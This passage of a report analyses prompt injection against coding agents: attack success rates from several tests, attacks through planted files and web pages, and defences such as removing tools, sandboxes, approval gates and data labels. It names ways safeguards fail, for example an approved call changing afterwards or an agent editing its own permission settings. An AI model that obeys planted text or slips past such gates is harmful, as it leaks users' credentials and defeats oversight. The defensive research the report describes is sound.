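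Claude Code was much harder to fool, and the researchers had to write a different file for it. According to Help Net Security, that file exposed the user's login token in about half of the tests, and the researchers ran code within the same session in about a fifth.

### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports much lower figures from a test that the company commissioned. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were public on July 17, 2026. It prepared 72 scenarios with planted instructions and ran each one 10 times, for 720 attempts per model and setting. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have caused irreversible harm such as sensitive data theft, financial fraud or credential phishing.

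None of the attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5 in auto mode, where a second model reviews most actions. With the permission checks bypassed and no reviewer, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or about two in 2,160 if that average covers the same three models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with Codex's automatic review (about 42 of 720) and 19.03% with full access (about 137 of 720).

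The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without the reviewer, so the test provides little evidence about how much the reviewer helped them. In Codex, the reviewer prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the figures when announcing that auto mode would become the default. But Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios from Anthropic, and it ran GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest reasoning setting and the Claude models at a setting described only as "high". OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer, which Anthropic says could change the results.

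Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which could have skewed the comparison either way. Attacks that work on one Claude model might carry over more easily to newer Claude models than to GPT-5.6 Sol. But Anthropic may have trained the newer models to resist attacks of this kind.

### Why a low rate does not close the route

Zero successes in a limited number of trials is compatible with a real rate above zero. If an event fails to occur in $n$ independent trials, the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is roughly

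$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 720 attempts, this gives a limit of about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario resemble each other far more than ten different attacks would. If each scenario counts only once, $n$ is 72 and the limit is about 4%. The correct limit probably lies between the two.

Even this limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Nobody adjusted the 72 scenarios after seeing how the tested models responded. In AgentLAB, allowing such revisions raised the attack success rate against GPT-5.1 about tenfold, but neither fixed nor revised attacks succeeded against Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The Trajectory Labs figures don't show whether revisions would make attacks on the newer Claude models more successful.

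The test also covered only part of what a coding agent does. Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same browser tools, which it had built itself, and left out the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. This made the comparison between the models fairer. But the typical danger for a programmer is text in a repository that leads the agent to run a harmful shell command. A model that ignores malicious instructions on a web page may still follow a project's setup instructions, because following them is part of its job.

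Claude Sonnet 5, one of the three models that stopped every attack in the Trajectory Labs test, has already been exploited in a separate demonstration. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that researchers got an attacker's code to run in Claude Code's auto mode, including with Sonnet 5, and in Codex with automatic review, while the agents were checking a third-party library for security flaws. Like 0DIN's attack, this was a proof of concept and doesn't measure how often tool chains can be exploited.

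Attacks that work through stored files can also get past models that do well on simpler tests. Vaughan (2026) summarises ClawTrojan, a study by Tan and colleagues with 362 scenarios in which harmful instructions build up in an agent's working files over several steps. According to this summary, the attacks succeeded in 95.5% of cases against GPT-5.4, 90.1% against GLM-5.1 and 88.0% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash when no defences were in place. Attack success rates against the same models were near zero on standard tests that try a single planted message.

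Simulated tests may also miss what happens in a company's automated build system, where an agent can start work on a proposed change before anyone has looked at it. *GitInject* (2026) points out that the change can include an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads before it reads the rest. A test that intercepts the agent's tool calls and returns prepared answers doesn't reproduce this setting, so it can't show whether an attack would work there.

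Finally, a rate that is low for one agent may still be enough for an attacker who reaches many. If each agent that reads a planted text has an independent chance $p$ of following it, the chance that at least one of $n$ agents does so is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

At the 0.09% success rate measured for the Claude models without a reviewer, a text that 1,000 agents read would have about a 59% chance of working at least once if the attempts were independent. Real attempts are not independent, since a wording that fails against a model once will tend to fail again. The 0.09% is also an average over many different attacks, whereas an attacker would plant only the one that worked best.

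## Removing or narrowing a tool

Training a model to ignore planted instructions makes an attack less likely to work. Removing a tool can make the attack impossible, by a short argument:

1. For text in a file or on a web page to end as a command, the agent needs a path from a source to a sink in the tool graph.
2. If the operator removes a tool that lies on every such path, no path is left.
3. So the attack fails, whatever the text persuades the model to do.

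Removing several tools works the same way. If $R$ is the set of removed tools, the removal blocks the attack when

$$\{t_1, \dots, t_n\} \cap R \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every path } t_1 \to \cdots \to t_n \text{ with } t_1 \in S,\ t_n \in K$$

A misled model can still output a call to the missing tool, but the harness has nothing to run. The planted text therefore has zero chance of causing a command to run, however many agents read it.

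The logic is sound, so the argument can fail only if a premise is false. The operator may have missed a source, a sink or an arrow, or the harness may still let the agent use the tool.

### What each removal leaves

The agent in the library upgrade example can fetch pages, read files, write files and run code. The table shows what happens if the operator removes one of these tools, assuming the code-execution tool is a general shell.

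| Tool removed | Listed routes left | What the other tools can still do |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Page fetcher | File → run; File → write → run | The executor can download pages |
| File reader | Page → run; Page → write → run | The executor can print files |
| File writer | Page → run; File → run | The executor can write files |
| Executor | None | The page fetcher can send secrets out, and the file writer can leave code for another program to run |

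All four attack paths remain open after the file reader is removed, because the shell forms a complete path by itself and can do the reader's job in the two paths that used it. Blocking every path therefore requires removing the shell or replacing it with a narrower tool.

Removing the executor breaks all four routes, but it doesn't protect secrets, because the page fetcher can still leak them through a web address, as the browser tool did in the Antigravity case. To prevent theft, the operator also has to restrict the fetcher. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests letting the assistant open only addresses that trusted sources have returned, and none that it has constructed itself.

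### Code that runs without the executor

Removing an agent's code-execution tool doesn't break the chain if another tool can also run code. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, warns that tools for reading and writing files often open unexpected routes to code execution. Some settings files contain commands that another program runs when it loads them, so an agent that can write to those files can run code without a code-execution tool. NVIDIA recommends letting agents write only to places from which nothing runs. That suits chat assistants, which supply most of the paper's examples, but a coding agent has to write to the project folder, which holds code meant to be run.

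If an agent has no tool for running code, the user may still run the attacker's code for it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a misled agent that adds a malicious package to a program's code and leaves the user to install it when the program fails to build. The user at least has a chance to read the change before running it, but the attack can still succeed if they install the package from their own terminal.

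Commands with harmless names pose a similar risk. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention `find`, which searches for files but can also execute code on each match. They suggest giving the agent a purpose-built search tool that can't execute code.

When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code drops allow-rules (rules that let actions skip review) known to permit arbitrary code execution. These include rules that cover the whole shell, any script interpreter or a package manager's run command. Anthropic calls its list a best effort and says that any such list will inevitably be incomplete. An operator who wanted to remove every tool that can run code would have to compile much the same list. It is safer to start with no tools and add the ones the task needs, because a forgotten tool then means a missing feature rather than a way for an attacker to run code.

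### Agents with only a code executor

In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) tested how removing tools affects two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. The tasks were 93 computations and 100 bug repairs from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects. Each agent attempted every task three times with each of three tool sets: its default tools, a shell and reading tools but no file editor, and a single tool that ran Python and shell code.

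The table compares the single tool with the cheaper of the other two sets.

| Agent and tasks | Change in pass rate (percentage points) | Change in cost |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Claude Code, computation | 0.00 | −24.6% |
| Codex, computation | +2.51 | −6.7% |
| Claude Code, repair | −1.67 | +14.4% |
| Codex, repair | +0.33 | −19.9% |

Only the two largest savings are statistically significant. No change in pass rate is significant, but with about 100 tasks in each row, a real difference of a few points could have gone undetected. In an earlier experiment, the academic coding agent SWE-agent solved 10.7 percentage points more problems with specialised tools than with a plain shell. Yang and colleagues think newer models have made this result partly out of date.

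They explain the tie by noting that Claude Code's tools for reading, searching and writing files mostly duplicate shell commands. Precise editing is the exception, and Claude Code produced about 40% more output on the repair tasks when it had to make every edit through a script.

Removing only the file reader from a coding agent should therefore make it only slightly less useful. It also adds very little security, because the agent can open the same files through the shell. Yang and colleagues ran no attacks, so the security claim is an inference from the overlap between the two tools. They also didn't test an agent with file tools but no executor, the restriction that would break the chain. That restriction would probably make the agent much less useful, since NVIDIA points out that an agent doing test-driven work has to run code to see the results.

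Removing the file reader may still help when a sandbox covers shell commands but not the reader, as in Claude Code. If the shell is then the agent's only way to open a file, the sandbox's limits apply to every read.

The experiment also shows why the harness has to enforce a removal. Claude Code can disable a tool when it starts, but Codex had no setting to turn off its editing tool, so Yang and colleagues told the model not to use it. In the runs they checked, Codex used the tool 344 times without the instruction, and with it, 7 times under one restricted set and 4 times under the other. The model mostly complied, but nobody was trying to make it disobey, as an attacker would.

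### Fixed commands and confined files

Narrowing a tool keeps it available but removes some of the actions it can take. To decide which actions to remove, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They turn this principle into six design patterns and apply them to ten hypothetical applications. They judge how much each design would reduce the agent's usefulness but don't measure it.

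The action selector, a strict design pattern for AI agents, lets the model choose only from a list of prepared commands and never shows it the results. The model may fill in blanks in a command, such as a customer number in a database query, and ordinary software can check each value before the command runs. Because the model never sees the results, text that an attacker has planted in them cannot influence it. But the designer has to foresee every useful action, and the agent can't repair code because it can't see why a test failed.

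A coding agent could use a weaker version, in which the model sees the results but can still run only the listed commands. This blocks both direct routes in the four-tool example, because a setup command planted in a web page or file isn't on the list. Both routes through the file writer stay open, because `npm test` is on the list. In its July guidance, NVIDIA treats test and installation commands as equivalent to running any command once an attacker can influence their input. Where a shell is unavoidable, NVIDIA recommends a strict list of commands inside an isolated environment. It also recommends allowing package installation only from validated repositories. That would stop an agent from installing a package from an address in a planted file, but it would also break any project that depends on unpublished code.

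Confining file reads to the project folder keeps the agent away from login keys and private files elsewhere on the computer, provided the same limit applies to the shell. It doesn't stop text that an attacker planted in the project from reaching the code-execution tool, and it doesn't protect access tokens stored in the project folder. The agent also can't do tasks that span several projects or depend on the user's settings. NVIDIA's January guidance suggests allowing the few outside reads that a sandbox needs while it starts, then blocking them.

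### Separating reading from acting

A designer can also limit when the agent has a tool. In the pattern that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call plan-then-execute, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls before it sees any untrusted content. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan contains one calendar read and one email to a fixed address. An attacker who plants a calendar entry can change the text of the email but can't add a call or change the recipient. In a related pattern, the model writes a complete program in advance, which allows more complicated plans.

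Fixing the plan in advance stops untrusted text from influencing which tool the agent calls, but not what a planned call contains. If the plan says "run the setup command from the guide", an attacker who controls the guide still chooses the command. A plan limited to harmless-looking commands can also be unsafe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an agent allowed only to find and move files could still move private ones to a public network drive. The agent also can't do tasks where the next step depends on the last result, which includes most debugging.

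For the library upgrade, the operator could instead split the job into two phases. The agent first reads the guide without an executor, then starts a new session with the executor but no page fetcher. The new session needs an empty context window so that the planted text is gone before the agent can run code. It must also not inherit free-form notes, because these would let planted text pass between sessions, as it did from Monday to Thursday in the earlier example. But without notes, the second phase gains little from the first.

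The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models and restricts what passes between them. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, and it can answer only in a narrow format, such as yes or no, a number, or a choice from a fixed list.

The format limits how much an attacker can pass across. An answer with $k$ possible values carries at most

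$$\log_2 k \text{ bits}$$

so a yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is far too little for a command. The quarantined model may still give the wrong answer. In one of the examples from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent sorts the user's Downloads folder by sending each file to a separate model, which returns only a category. A hostile file can get itself put in the wrong place, but it can't affect how the agent treats any other file.

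Sometimes the agent has to pass on text that can't be chosen from a short list, such as an email address found in a document. The quarantined model can store the text as a named variable. The privileged model refers to the variable by name without seeing its contents, and ordinary software fills in the value when the call runs. This protects the privileged model but not necessarily the tool that receives the text. If that tool executes code, the attacker's text still runs.

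*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses these agents formally and concludes that an injection can't add a tool call to a fixed plan but can corrupt an answer that the plan uses. In one example, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, which the plan sends. A monitor can catch this if labels follow the private data. But if the plan branches on an answer, the choice of branch can reveal something about the notes even though the agent sends no labelled text.

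For software engineering, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think the safest design is to have the quarantined model turn outside documentation into a strict list of the library's functions, with names limited to 30 characters, for example. This would cut both direct routes from the upgrade guide and the library's notes. A 30-character name can still hold several words, and they call a successful injection unlikely but not impossible. The privileged model also loses the explanations and code samples, which are often the reason for reading documentation. If it then installs and runs the library, any malicious code inside still runs.

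*Twin Agent* (2026) loosens the format to recover some of what is lost. An exploring agent reads the untrusted material and sends only short hints to a second agent that can act, and the designer sets how much the hints may contain. In tests that included a version of SWE-bench with planted instructions, the design kept much of the original agent's usefulness and substantially reduced successful attacks. But it has no formal guarantee, and a stronger attack might defeat it.

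### Sandboxes and NVIDIA's controls

A sandbox limits commands that are already running, unlike the methods so far, which all restrict what the model can request. NVIDIA's January guidance lists three controls as required, all enforced by the operating system or otherwise outside the agent's control.

- **Block network connections except to known-good addresses.** This stops code on the machine from sending secrets to an attacker or opening a live connection. It would also have stopped 0DIN's demonstration, in which the harmful code came from the attacker's server during setup. The agent can no longer install packages or test against online services unless someone lists the addresses.
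- **Block writes outside the project folder.** This closes the route through files that run automatically when a terminal or other program starts. The agent can't install software for the whole computer or change the user's settings.
- **Block writes to agent configuration files, including those in the project.** These include instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and settings that start other programs. The user has to edit them by hand, and approving the agent's request must not override the block. An ordinary notes file is still open, so this cuts only part of the path between sessions.

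None of the three stops planted code from running inside the sandbox, where it can still delete or alter the project. The user may later run the altered code outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's guidance excludes manipulated output from its scope and treats it as the user's responsibility.

NVIDIA also recommends further controls for the risks that remain:

- blocking reads outside the project folder
- sandboxing the whole code editor and everything it starts, because many products sandbox only shell commands
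- running the sandbox in a virtual machine, so that a flaw in the operating system's core doesn't expose the user's computer
- asking for approval each time an action would break the isolation, without remembering earlier answers
- giving the agent only the credentials that the current task needs, preferably ones that expire quickly
- regularly destroying and rebuilding the sandbox, so that secrets and old code don't accumulate

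In its July post, NVIDIA reports that well-configured network limits slowed its testers and made their attacks less reliable, because the testers had to do everything through the agent. They still obtained credentials, which the agent revealed in its chat replies. An attacker who only plants a file usually can't see those replies, so this weakness matters less for a coding agent on a laptop. NVIDIA gives no success rates with or without the limits.

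How much usefulness an agent loses in a sandbox depends on its task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect no loss for an agent that analyses database results in Python, since the analysis needs no outside connection, but a significant loss for a software engineering agent limited to trusted documentation and code. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

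### The Rule of Two as a choice of what to remove

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, limits an agent's abilities rather than its individual tools. The agent must give up one of three abilities: processing untrustworthy input, accessing sensitive systems or data, or changing state or communicating externally. Meta says the rule applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

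Giving up A removes the sources from the tool graph, and giving up C removes the sinks. Giving up B leaves the path intact, but an attacker who follows it reaches nothing valuable.

Meta's own coding example removes A, the agent's exposure to untrusted input. A company's internal coding agent can reach production systems and change them, so the operator filters everything it reads by author and has people review material that the filter wrongly excludes. The agent keeps its code-execution tool and can still do the work that depends on it. This approach wouldn't suit the library upgrade, where the user needs the agent to read a guide and code that strangers wrote.

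Without C, the agent could describe the upgrade but not carry it out. Giving up B is more practical. The agent works on a copy of the project in a disposable machine with no credentials, and the user inspects the result before using it. An attack could still ruin the copy or slip something harmful into the result. This option fails if the code is private or the tests need access to a real database.

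Meta also allows an agent to switch between combinations during a session. For example, it could browse the internet without access to private data, then gain access to internal systems while permanently losing the ability to communicate. This prevents data theft, but any text an attacker planted stays in the context window. If the agent can still run commands on the internal systems, it again has both a source (the planted text) and a sink (the commands). A coding agent would also have to lose its code-execution tool or start a new session.

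Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents and reports no test of how much usefulness an agent loses under each combination. It admits that some valuable uses, such as background processes, are hard to fit into the rule. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that agents built for one application can be secure, but that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they and their defences depend on current language models. Supervision, such as human approval, is the remaining option for tasks that need all three abilities at once.

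## Requiring human approval between tools

An approval gate leaves all the tools in place but requires a person's approval between them. The agent can still read a stranger's upgrade guide and run commands, but a command it took from the guide can't run until someone approves it.

Removing a tool can bring the chance of an attack down to zero, whereas a gate only lowers it. Suppose planted text gets the model to request a harmful call with probability $p$, the gate holds that call with probability $h$, and the person who sees the approval prompt refuses with probability $c$. The harmful call then runs with probability

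$$p\,(1 - hc)$$

Approval can't stop the harmful call if the gate never holds it ($h = 0$), however careful the user is, or if the user approves everything ($c = 0$), wherever the gate is placed. The rule for which calls to hold mainly determines $h$, while the prompt's content and the user's attention determine $c$.

### How an approval works

Suppose the agent in the library upgrade example finds a setup command in the guide and tries to run it. An approval gate then works in five steps.

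1. The harness intercepts the call before it reaches the code executor.
2. The harness stores the call with all its arguments and holds it. If nobody answers within a set time, it refuses the call.
3. The harness shows the user what the call will do, working from the stored call and not from the agent's description of it.
4. The user allows or refuses the call.
5. If the user allows it, the harness runs the stored call exactly as shown. If the agent changes anything in the meantime, the changed version is a new call and needs its own approval.

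Showing the approver what a command will do is hard for a coding agent, because a command such as `npm test` doesn't reveal the code it will run, and the harness can't always determine that code beforehand.

### Trust questions, plans and later reviews

In an approval gate, the user approves or rejects one specific tool call after the agent has chosen it and before it runs. Coding agents also prompt users for similar-looking decisions at other times.

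Some agents ask at the start of a session whether the user trusts the folder. The user answers before the agent has read anything, so they can't base the answer on any particular command. In Forever Security's laboratory test, for example, the folder that held the planted file was already marked as trusted in Codex.

Other agents ask the user to approve a plan. Devin, a coding agent, stops for the user to approve its plan and again for the user to review the finished change (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*). Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one. But a step such as "follow the setup instructions in the guide" doesn't show the user which command the agent will run, because the agent may not have opened the guide yet.

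Users can review an agent's edits after it makes them and reject them before they reach anyone else, but reviewing a command after it runs can't undo sending a login token to an attacker.

### Approval in 21 production systems

Approval gates are among the most common protections in commercial agents. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 production systems as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Devin, and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is working, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let someone write rules for the agent. None of the 21 lets users label data as trusted or untrusted, although eight of the 59 academic papers in the survey propose this.

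Most of the approval prompts identified concern a single command and show only its raw text. Agents tend to show more detail, such as a line-by-line comparison of old and new code, only for file edits. Users therefore often have the least information when deciding whether to approve a command that an attacker planted.

The survey relies on public documentation, so it could have missed protections that companies don't describe. Wang and colleagues take the companies' similar choices as evidence that involving a human is more reliable than fully automated judgment. The count shows what companies found practical to ship, but it doesn't measure how many attacks approval stops. Wang and colleagues also wrote that no deployed system trusts a model alone to decide whether an action is safe. That claim is harder to defend now that Claude Code starts terminal sessions in auto mode, where a second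 model reviews most actions.

The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) found that coding agents typically ask for approval before running terminal commands, accessing files outside the working folder, or taking destructive actions such as deleting files. It also notes that there is little research on human approval for agents.

### Where to put the gate

A hypothetical session has 40 tool calls: 24 reads of files and web pages, 8 file edits and 8 executions. Untrusted content influenced 2 of the executions, and the other 6 came only from the user's request and the user's own code. The number of approval prompts depends on which calls require approval.

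| Calls that the gate holds | Prompts | Share about the 2 risky executions |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Every call | 40 | 5% |
| Every edit and execution | 16 | 12.5% |
| Every execution | 8 | 25% |
| Executions influenced by untrusted content | 2 | 100% |

All four placements hold the 2 risky executions for approval, so a perfectly attentive user would be equally safe from them under any of the four. But real users get approval fatigue, and in the first row they have to find the 2 prompts that matter among 38 others.

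The additional prompts in the first row add little protection against planted commands. When the agent asks to read a file, the user usually doesn't know what is in it either, so they can't yet judge whether it is safe. Requiring approval for reads makes more sense for files that hold secrets, because the file name alone may be enough reason to refuse.

If an operator requires approval only for code execution, an attacker can still misuse the page fetcher and the file writer, just as they could if the executor were removed. The operator therefore also needs controls such as network limits and protected files.

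The policy in the last row produces the fewest approval prompts but covers only attacks. If the agent misreads the user's instruction and deletes a shared branch, the call runs without a prompt because no untrusted content was involved. The gate also has to identify which executions the untrusted content influenced, which is much harder than recognising an execution.

### Tracking where data came from

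Information-flow control, a technique from computer security, attaches a label to each piece of data and carries it along as programs use the data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a study led by Microsoft researchers, explain how this works for agents. In the simplest version, each item is either trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$). If the agent derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the label of $z$ combines the two earlier labels:

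$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y, \qquad T \sqcup T = T, \qquad T \sqcup U = U$$

Anything that depends even partly on untrusted data is labeled untrusted. The context window also has a label, which combines the labels of everything in it. Before each tool call that could do harm, ordinary software checks the labels. If the model made the decision in a trusted context and the arguments that matter are trusted, the call runs without human approval. Otherwise, the harness holds it until a person approves it.

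Labels can also protect secrets by listing who may read each item. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. The harness can then allow a message without asking for human approval if every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

These rules are reliable because the model doesn't apply them, but they mark too much as untrusted. Suppose the agent in the 40-call session opens a stranger's web page after its second execution. The rules then mark the whole context as untrusted, so the gate holds all 6 remaining executions for approval, even though the page influenced only 2 of them.

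One remedy is to keep untrusted text out of the main context. Fides, an earlier system from Microsoft, does this with the dual LLM pattern, but lets the planning model open a variable that holds untrusted text if necessary, which makes the planner's context untrusted from then on. Another remedy is to pass on a label only when the data affected the output. According to Wang and colleagues, one such design matched the stricter rule in more than 85% of cases, but this approach gives up some security to reduce the number of labels.

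### Where tracking fails

Conventional tracking tools follow data through a program's fixed instructions, which a language model doesn't have. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes three resulting problems. A model may paraphrase or translate an attacker's text, so a search for copied words finds nothing. The text may influence which tool the model chooses even if none of its words appear in the call. The agent may also store the text and use it several steps or sessions later, as in the Monday and Thursday example.

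*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' actions, similarly concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from influence as well as content. Labelling the whole context covers both the paraphrase and the influenced choice because the label applies however the model used the text, but it adds approval prompts. The harness also has to save the label with the stored notes and restore it in the next session.

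*Ghost in the Agent* proposes NeuroTaint, which reconstructs how untrusted input affected tool calls, even when the agent paraphrased that input or reused it later. NeuroTaint analyzes records of the agent's actions offline, so it can help explain an attack but can't pause a tool call while the agent is running.

A coding agent's tool call can also load untrusted code from disk. If an earlier session had copied a stranger's code into the project, a tracker that labels only the call would still let `npm test` run in a trusted context. To catch this, the tracker would have to label files on disk and check every file the tests load.

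Someone also has to assign the first labels correctly. This is easy for a web page but harder for a project folder that contains the user's code, downloaded libraries and contributions from strangers. Wang and colleagues suggest that no product offers labelling because users are used to judging whether an action is risky, but not whether a data source is trusted. They call this a remaining hypothesis, after noting that companies haven't adopted even the designs that ask little of users.

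### Microsoft's measurements of autonomy

Earlier studies reported that agents with information-flow control completed up to 30% fewer tasks than agents without it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison was unfair because the studies tested the protected agents without human help, while the unprotected agents would in practice have stopped repeatedly for approval. They propose two metrics that count the approvals.

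Let $v(\tau_i)$ be the number of calls in the agent's run on task $i$ that fail the label check and so need a person. The first measure, human-in-the-loop load, adds up these interventions over the completed tasks:

$$\text{load} = \sum_{i\ \text{completed}} v(\tau_i)$$

The second measure is the share of all $n$ tasks that the agent completes with at most $k$ interventions each:

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\,i : \text{task } i \text{ completed and } v(\tau_i) \le k\,\}\bigr|$$

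TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 counts only tasks that the agent finishes alone, while TCR@∞ allows any number of approvals.

Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, an agent that is given the labels and rules and tries to account for them when planning. Fides enforces similar rules but doesn't give them to its planner, so the planner may open untrusted text unnecessarily and then need approval for everything afterwards. Prudentia must state a plan, including the tools to call next, before it opens a variable.

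Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving calls one by one. In the paper's example, an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each needing a potentially harmful tool call. If the user endorses the email, it becomes trusted and the agent does all ten without further approval. Otherwise, the user has to approve each call. If the agent only needs to read something to the user, with no risky calls afterwards, Prudentia can open it without prompting the user.

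Endorsement makes safety depend on one decision. A user who endorses a long upgrade guide without noticing a planted line has in effect approved whatever command that line leads to. If the command had needed its own approval, the user would at least have seen it.

The main test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. The table shows the results with GPT-5, averaged over five runs. The basic agent needs approval for every call that could have consequences. "Basic with labels" is the same agent, but it needs approval only for calls that fail the label check.

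| Agent | Interventions on completed tasks | Completed with none | Completed with any number |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Basic | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Basic with labels | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| Fides | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

Labels alone reduced interventions by about a fifth, while Prudentia needed about a seventh as many as the basic agent, so most of the reduction came from planning around the labels. Prudentia also completed more tasks than the basic agent.

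The benefit depended on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 interventions and Fides needed 7.8, and both completed fewer tasks than the basic agent. The load counts only interventions on tasks that succeed, so it can be misleading when agents complete different numbers of tasks. With GPT-4o, the only model with cost estimates, Prudentia also cost roughly four to ten times as much to run as the basic agent with labels, though it averaged less than seven cents in every group of tasks.

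Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, where an agent has to post a comment or upvote a post on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites that contain planted instructions. The instructions diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. They never diverted Prudentia, and it needed no human approvals, because the agent can upvote a post without reading it.

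These results are encouraging for the last row of the 40-call table, but they don't show that a coding agent could cut its approval prompts from 8 to 2. Upgrading a library depends heavily on what the untrusted guide contains, unlike upvoting a post. The AgentDojo tasks are also short, and the basic agent needed at most four approvals for nearly all the tasks it completed successfully. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the labels are correct and that people stop every attack they see, which sets $c$ to 1. They present label checks as a replacement for approval only against attacks, since the checks don't catch a model's own mistakes.

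### A gate for OpenClaw

Without origin tracking, a gate has to judge a call by its contents. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gate for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. The gate allows commands on a safe list unless they touch sensitive files. It then checks other calls for disguised intent, known attack patterns and attempts to act outside the sandbox, and assigns each a risk level. Under the strict setting used in the tests, calls of medium risk or higher need approval, and the gate refuses the most dangerous ones by default.

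Shan and colleagues ran 47 attack scenarios on each of six models, with and without the gate. The percentages below are the shares of attacks stopped. The figures with the gate count the attacks stopped without it plus the additional ones the gate blocked.

| Model | Without the gate | With the gate | Additional attacks stopped |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% | 4 |
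| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% | 2 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% | 1 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the gate. Across all six models, 156 attacks got through without the gate, and the gate stopped 18 of them, or about 12%, so $hc$ in the earlier formula was about 0.12.

This figure is low because the gate didn't detect most of the attacks. Careless users can't explain it, since Shan and colleagues leave tests with human operators to later work. The gate compares calls with patterns that its designers foresaw, and it checks each call separately, so a harmful sequence of ordinary-looking steps can pass. Its list of safe commands includes `npm test`, so it would let through both routes in the library upgrade example that end in a test run.

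In one scenario that closely matches the attack examined here, the user asks for a summary of a file that contains instructions to send the computer's environment variables to a stranger. Claude and Qwen refused with and without the gate, and GPT's behaviour varied. Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek carried out the instructions both times, so the gate failed to stop a command that came from a planted file. A gate that tracked origins would have held that command, whatever it looked like, if the file had been labelled correctly.

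### What makes an approval meaningful

Pausing the right tool call for approval is of little use unless the approval determines what runs next. Deployed agents have sometimes run something different from what the approval prompt showed. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets out what an approval must guarantee even if an attacker fully controls the agent.

They borrow part of their standard from European payment rules. When a customer approves a remote payment, the approval code has to be linked to the amount and the payee, the customer has to see both, and a change to either cancels the code. For an agent, the main conditions are:

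- **No route around the gate.** The agent can't answer the prompt itself, forge an answer or reach the tool another way. If the agent can edit its own permission settings, for example, it may be able to remove the gate.
- **A prompt produced outside the agent.** Trusted software writes the prompt from the stored call. If the agent's own explanation appears at all, it is in a separate area marked as unverified.
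- **Approval of the exact action.** The approval covers every argument, so the agent can't change a file name or address afterwards.
- **Single use.** One approval allows one execution and expires if nobody uses it.

Kodathala and colleagues also want limits on how many requests an agent can make, a signed record that outsiders can check, and allow-rules that cover no more than the user agreed to. Their allow-rules fix every argument except those the user has explicitly allowed to vary within a limit, and each rule expires after a set time or number of uses. By comparison, the Claude Code allow-rule described earlier covers any command that begins with `npm test` and carries over to later sessions.

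They audited ten open runtimes, the packages developers use to build and run agents. They could test eight of them for whether the approved call was the one that ran. Three passed, one passed in part, and four allowed the call to change after approval. They could test seven for limits on repeated requests within a run, and none had any. The audit left out Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, so it doesn't show how the best-known coding agents would do.

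### Tests of a trusted display

Kodathala and colleagues built Agent Step-Up, a gate that meets these conditions. It runs on a separate computer that the agent can't control. The gate writes the approval card from the stored call, the user signs the approval with a phone, and the gate then runs only that call. Using a program that checks security protocols, they proved that the gate runs only what the user approved, and no more than once per approval. The proof that the user approved the action assumes that the user decides from the trusted part of the card and ignores the agent's explanation.

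They then had 15 language models approve or refuse requests, including 23 attacks and 11 harmless near misses, which resembled attacks but did what the user had asked. Each model judged every request from the agent's description alone and again from the trusted card.

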